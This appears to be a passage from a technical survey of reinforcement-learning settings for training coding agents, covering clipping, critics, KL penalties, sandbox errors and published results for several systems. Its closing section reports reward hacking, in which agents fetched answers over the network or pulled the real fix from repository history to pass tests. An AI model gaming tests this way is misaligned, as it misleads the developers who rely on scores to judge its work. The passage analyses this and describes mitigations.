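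Park and colleagues' analysis of clipping suggests that loosening the upper bound or tightening the lower bound raises entropy. The rule makes both changes for the attempts with the most entropy and the opposite changes for those with the least, so it tends to widen differences in entropy as a side effect. ADAPO, by contrast, loosens the upper bound when entropy is too low.

The rule also can't detect a general collapse in entropy, because h is measured only relative to other attempts in the same minibatch. If every attempt's entropy lies between 0.010 and 0.011 nats, the attempt at 0.011 still gets h = 1. Averaging entropy over a whole attempt can also hide a coding agent's few uncertain decisions among thousands of copied tokens.

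The trained models solved 43.0 and 60.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, which were strong results for open models of their size in March 2026. The paper doesn't compare its clip with a fixed clip range, so these results don't show that the clip helped.

Supervised training may explain most of the improvement. On a 200-task subset, it raised the smaller model's score from 13.5 to 39.0 per cent before any reinforcement learning. The final score, 43.0 per cent, is only 4 points higher and was measured on all 500 tasks. The standard error with 200 tasks is about 3.4 points, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is uncertain.

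### GLM-5 and Composer 2

Companies publish less about their training settings than academic researchers do. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, is unusually specific about its reasoning stage, which covers mathematics, science, code and tool use. This stage used GRPO with clip bounds of 0.2 and 0.28, groups of 32 attempts and no KL penalty.

However, this stage trained only on fresh data, so the published bounds had little or no effect. A separate rule did have an effect, by dropping any token whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the training and sampling engines.

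The developers then trained GLM-5 on more than 10,000 software tasks, as well as other tasks, while continuing to collect attempts in the background. Here they compared the current policy's token probabilities directly with those recorded during sampling, and clipped each token's ratio on both sides. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that recomputing the old probabilities could cause collapse.

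GLM-5's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, but some fast versions of this step could return different tokens for the same input. With these versions, performance dropped drastically and entropy fell sharply after a few training steps. A slower, deterministic version solved the problem. A developer who saw only the entropy curve might have added an entropy bonus or changed the clipping range, but neither would have addressed the cause.

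Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. The company used groups of attempts instead of a critic and never trained on the same task twice. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't specify the group size, any clip bounds, or whether training included an entropy bonus.

Cursor's report explains why the company stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass, but a small length penalty leaves four with a reward of 1.00 and four with 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 gives advantages of +1 and −1, so a trivial difference in length would affect training as much as if half the attempts had failed.

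Unlike DeepSWE's developers, Composer 2's kept a KL penalty. They estimated the divergence with −ln r, where r is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Many open-source trainers instead use (r − 1) − ln r, which varies less when the two models are similar. When r is 100, however, the second formula gives 94, while −ln r is −4.6. A few such tokens can make the estimate extremely noisy, much as rare tokens distort PPO's ratio.

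Both average performance and the best result from several attempts improved throughout Composer 2's training, which suggests that the agent did not merely become more consistent. DeepSWE solved 71 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems in at least one of 16 attempts, but its announcement doesn't give the same figure for the starting model, so it is unclear whether training widened the range of bugs it could fix. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces EntroPO, a related method that trains agents on preferences between attempts and adds an entropy term to keep solutions diverse.

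### KAT-Coder and its critic

Kuaishou chose PPO with a critic for KAT-Coder-V2.5, partly because coding tools often summarise a long session or hand parts of it to sub-agents. One session then becomes several training samples with the same outcome but different beginnings. This leaves GRPO with no obvious group of comparable attempts, whereas a critic can predict the value of each sample separately.

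The company also wanted to penalise local mistakes, such as a malformed tool call, without lowering the probability of the whole attempt, so its reward has several parts. The largest depends on passing every test, both those that reveal the bug and those that already passed. Smaller penalties apply to repeated text and faulty tool calls. Failed attempts can earn partial credit for passing some tests or finding the right files.

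The score for finding files combines precision P, the share of retrieved files that are relevant, and recall R, the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

If two files are relevant, an agent that retrieves both along with eight irrelevant ones scores 0.56, the same as an agent that retrieves only one of the two and nothing else. The formula penalises a fairly broad search only lightly, which suits an agent that must explore before it can edit. It also lets training distinguish the nearly correct repair from the edit to the documentation, the two failures described earlier.

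The critic receives information that the agent doesn't have, which may include test results, later turns and even the final reward. The developers expect this to make its predictions more accurate. But a critic that is given the final reward R can predict R at every step. With γ = 1 and no other rewards, every prediction error would then be zero, so every advantage would also be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

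Giving the critic information about later turns can also bias the policy gradient, because those turns depend on the action being judged. A baseline adds no bias if it is independent of that action. Qi and colleagues gave their critic the correct answer to a problem, which is safer because the answer is fixed before the attempt begins. KAT-Coder-V2.5, which used a hindsight critic, scored 65.2 per cent on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. The hindsight critic evidently didn't prevent a good result, but we can't tell whether it helped without a run that used an ordinary critic.

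The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives the standard clipped objective but not ε, γ, λ, the number of updates per batch or the weights of the different rewards. Readers therefore can't calculate how much the final test result affects the first turn, or tell how often clipping takes effect.

### Errors that look like algorithmic failures

Kuaishou's most useful finding may be that its test environments were unreliable. When it trained an earlier model, KAT-Coder-V2, runs often crashed or the model improved slowly. The developers first blamed the algorithm and put considerable effort into adjusting its settings. An audit then found that the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs its code, had caused at least one failure in about 16 per cent of attempts.

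Some sandboxes timed out because their disks were nearly full. Others passed the wrong settings to the test program, which corrupted the results of 6 to 7 per cent of samples. After the developers reduced the overall error rate to below 2 per cent, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

A false pass does the most damage on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail but an error marks one as successful, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. PPO's clip works the same way whether the reward is right or wrong, so it doesn't correct the error. If 6 to 7 per cent of results are wrong and the errors are independent, around 40 per cent of groups in which every attempt fails will contain at least one false pass.

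Kuaishou also found mismatches between the tokens its agent chose and the tokens its trainer used. The same string can be split into tokens in more than one way, so if the trainer converts an agent's output to text and back, it may calculate probability ratios for tokens the agent never chose. These mismatches occurred in about 40 per cent of samples with around 200 turns. Both Kuaishou and Zhipu AI now pass the original tokens directly to the trainer.

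### How the published settings compare

*BoostAPR* (2026), a study of automated program repair, gives a fuller account of its training settings. It used PPO with a critic, batches of 64 tasks with four attempts at each, and four passes over each batch. Its clip and credit settings (ε = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95) are close to those of the original robotics experiments. At these values, a prediction error loses half its weight over about 11 tokens. That would be a serious problem if the only reward came at the end, but BoostAPR uses shaped rewards, which provide feedback more often.

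It also has an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and an initial KL coefficient of 0.001. If the KL penalty pulls towards a fixed reference model, the earlier formula would give a sampling temperature of 11 on tasks without useful advantages, well above the point where the output becomes gibberish. The KL coefficient adapts during training, which may prevent this.

| System | Clip range | Critic | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
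|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | wider upper bound, values not given | no | none | none |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | 0.8 to 1.28 | no | none | none in the objective |
| Composer 2 | not given | no | yes, weight not given | not given |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | equal bounds, value not given | yes | none in the objective | none in the objective |
| SWE-Fuse | depends on entropy, limits not given | no | not given | not given |
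| BoostAPR | 0.8 to 1.2 | yes | 0.001 at first, then adaptive | 0.01 |

The successful systems differ in their use of critics and KL penalties, so neither choice seems decisive on its own. Few of them use an explicit entropy bonus, and DeepSWE's developers report that it did harm.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

An agent can also earn the full reward by finding the answer instead of working it out. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards in one case from SWE-rebench V2, a set of coding tasks. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on the web framework Django retrieved the real fix from the repository's history. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a genuine solution. The clip only slows this down. If the first token of a command that retrieves the answer has probability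 0.01 and the clip is the only constraint, that probability can reach 0.5 in 22 batches with an upper bound of 1.2, or in 16 with a bound of 1.28. A critic doesn't help, because it correctly learns that looking up the answer raises the expected reward. Developers have to remove the shortcut, for example by deleting later commits, blocking network access and restoring the original test files before scoring.
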